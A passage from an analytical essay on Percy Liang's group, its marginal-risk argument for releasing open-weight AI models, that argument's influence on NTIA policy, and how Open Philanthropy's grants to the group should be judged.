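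The short lag between closed and open models changes the assessment of software flaws in the table above. The best closed models now solve nearly all of Cybench, the group's hacking benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If open models are four months behind in hacking too, they can complete tasks a little over half as long as the best closed models can. They may be further behind, since the four-month figure comes from a general index, which needn't match any one skill.

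The sixth step in the table assumed that defenders would keep better access to good tools. If a developer gives defenders a new closed model first, the defenders may have only a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can download a similar model. Finding flaws may be harder than repairing them, since the agents in BountyBench were much worse at it. The conclusion that marginal risk was low was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it needs new evidence now.

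Not all developers look for that evidence. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes companies for deciding on releases by their own changing standards, without outside oversight. It reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models without publishing evaluations comparable to those done for another recent release.

Liang's own models probably add little to this risk. Marin's Snowball model was well behind the best open-weight models of its size, so an attacker could easily find something better. The marginal risk of releasing Snowball was therefore low by the group's test. This reasoning would not apply to a future Marin model that matched the best open ones, which the team is trying to build.

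### Effects on policy

The group's clearest opportunity to influence policy came in the United States. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, to report on the benefits and risks of open weights. The NTIA then asked the public more than 50 questions. A week later, Kapoor and colleagues presented their paper in a blog post as a contribution to the debate that the agency had to assess.

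In a July 2024 report, the NTIA assessed the added risk from open weights and recommended that the government not restrict them for the time being, but monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew. This was close to what Liang and his co-authors wanted, and they very likely had some influence on the wording. But many companies had asked for the same result, so the agency might well have reached it without Liang and his co-authors.

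Other researchers took up the framework too. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, summarises the brief and lists the six steps. Tse and colleagues also use marginal risk, alongside tests of the worst a modified model could do. In Europe, negotiators had agreed to exempt open models from parts of the EU AI Act before Bommasani and colleagues published their brief, which describes the exemption, so the dates don't support a claim that the brief influenced that decision.

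In 2025 and 2026 the American debate was mostly about China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan described open weights as having "geostrategic value", according to HackerNoon's *Open-Source AI Is Being Embraced By China and the US*. In the summer of 2026, senior officials said they had evidence that the Chinese company Moonshot had secretly trained on its American rivals' models, according to The American Conservative's *Zuckerberg Unveils AI Manifesto, Calls for Openness, Swipes at Rivals*. The administration had also hinted at a ban on open models.

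Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded with a public letter in support of open AI. *Public Intelligence*, a blog post from July, reports that the whole technology sector apart from Anthropic signed it. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Huang's family foundation had donated the computing power for Marin's largest model, so he and Liang were already allies of a sort. But the industry had so much at stake that it hardly needed an academic framework to persuade it, and the officials complained mainly about stolen technology rather than misuse.

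### Open Philanthropy's grantees on both sides

Open Philanthropy did not list releasing models or arguing for openness among the stated purposes of its five grants to Liang's group. Kapoor and colleagues thanked Schmidt Futures, the McGovern Foundation and a Stanford HAI programme for supporting their paper, but not Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's second general grant to Liang was in effect when the 2022 proposal, the 2023 brief and the 2024 paper came out, so it may have paid for some of his time, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

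People funded by Open Philanthropy took both sides of the debate over open weights. Dawn Song, whose security research at Berkeley it has funded, co-authored the 2024 paper. Open Philanthropy has also given grants to GovAI, where many of the people who made the opposing case worked. Jacob Steinhardt, one of Liang's students, helped write a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI that Kapoor and colleagues cite among the warnings. A funder that lets researchers choose their own agenda will often support both sides of an argument, so it is hard to infer a position on open weights from Open Philanthropy's choice of grantees.

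### Three ways to read the record

One reading is that the advocacy offsets the safety gains. This reading assumes that open models add serious risk, that Liang's arguments led to more releases or weaker rules than there would otherwise have been, and that the grants helped him make those arguments. The first assumption has become more plausible as open models have improved. The NTIA's approach gives some support to the second, but the pressure from industry makes a large effect unlikely. The third has the least support, because the known funding for the 2024 paper came from elsewhere. The grants may have helped indirectly, because a professor known for safety research is more persuasive when he says a risk is small.

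A more favourable reading is that openness serves safety. This depends on the assumptions that outsiders with access to weights will find and fix more problems than attackers will cause, and that companies would not otherwise give researchers enough access. The group's trouble with calibration supports the point about access. The strings of text that defeated closed models support the claim that outsiders find problems, but attackers can use the same strings. The argument was stronger in 2022, when Liang combined broad access with staged release and a review board, than it is for weights that a company publishes without testing.

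The advocacy could also be treated as separate from the grants, in which case it should count neither for nor against them. The acknowledgements suggest that the funding was mostly separate, but the people and ideas overlapped. Liang and Bommasani worked on HELM, the transparency index and the policy papers at the same time, and the 2023 brief relied on the index's scores to show that open developers were more transparent. Someone who credits Open Philanthropy with the index, which none of its grants mentions, would also have to give it some responsibility for the brief.
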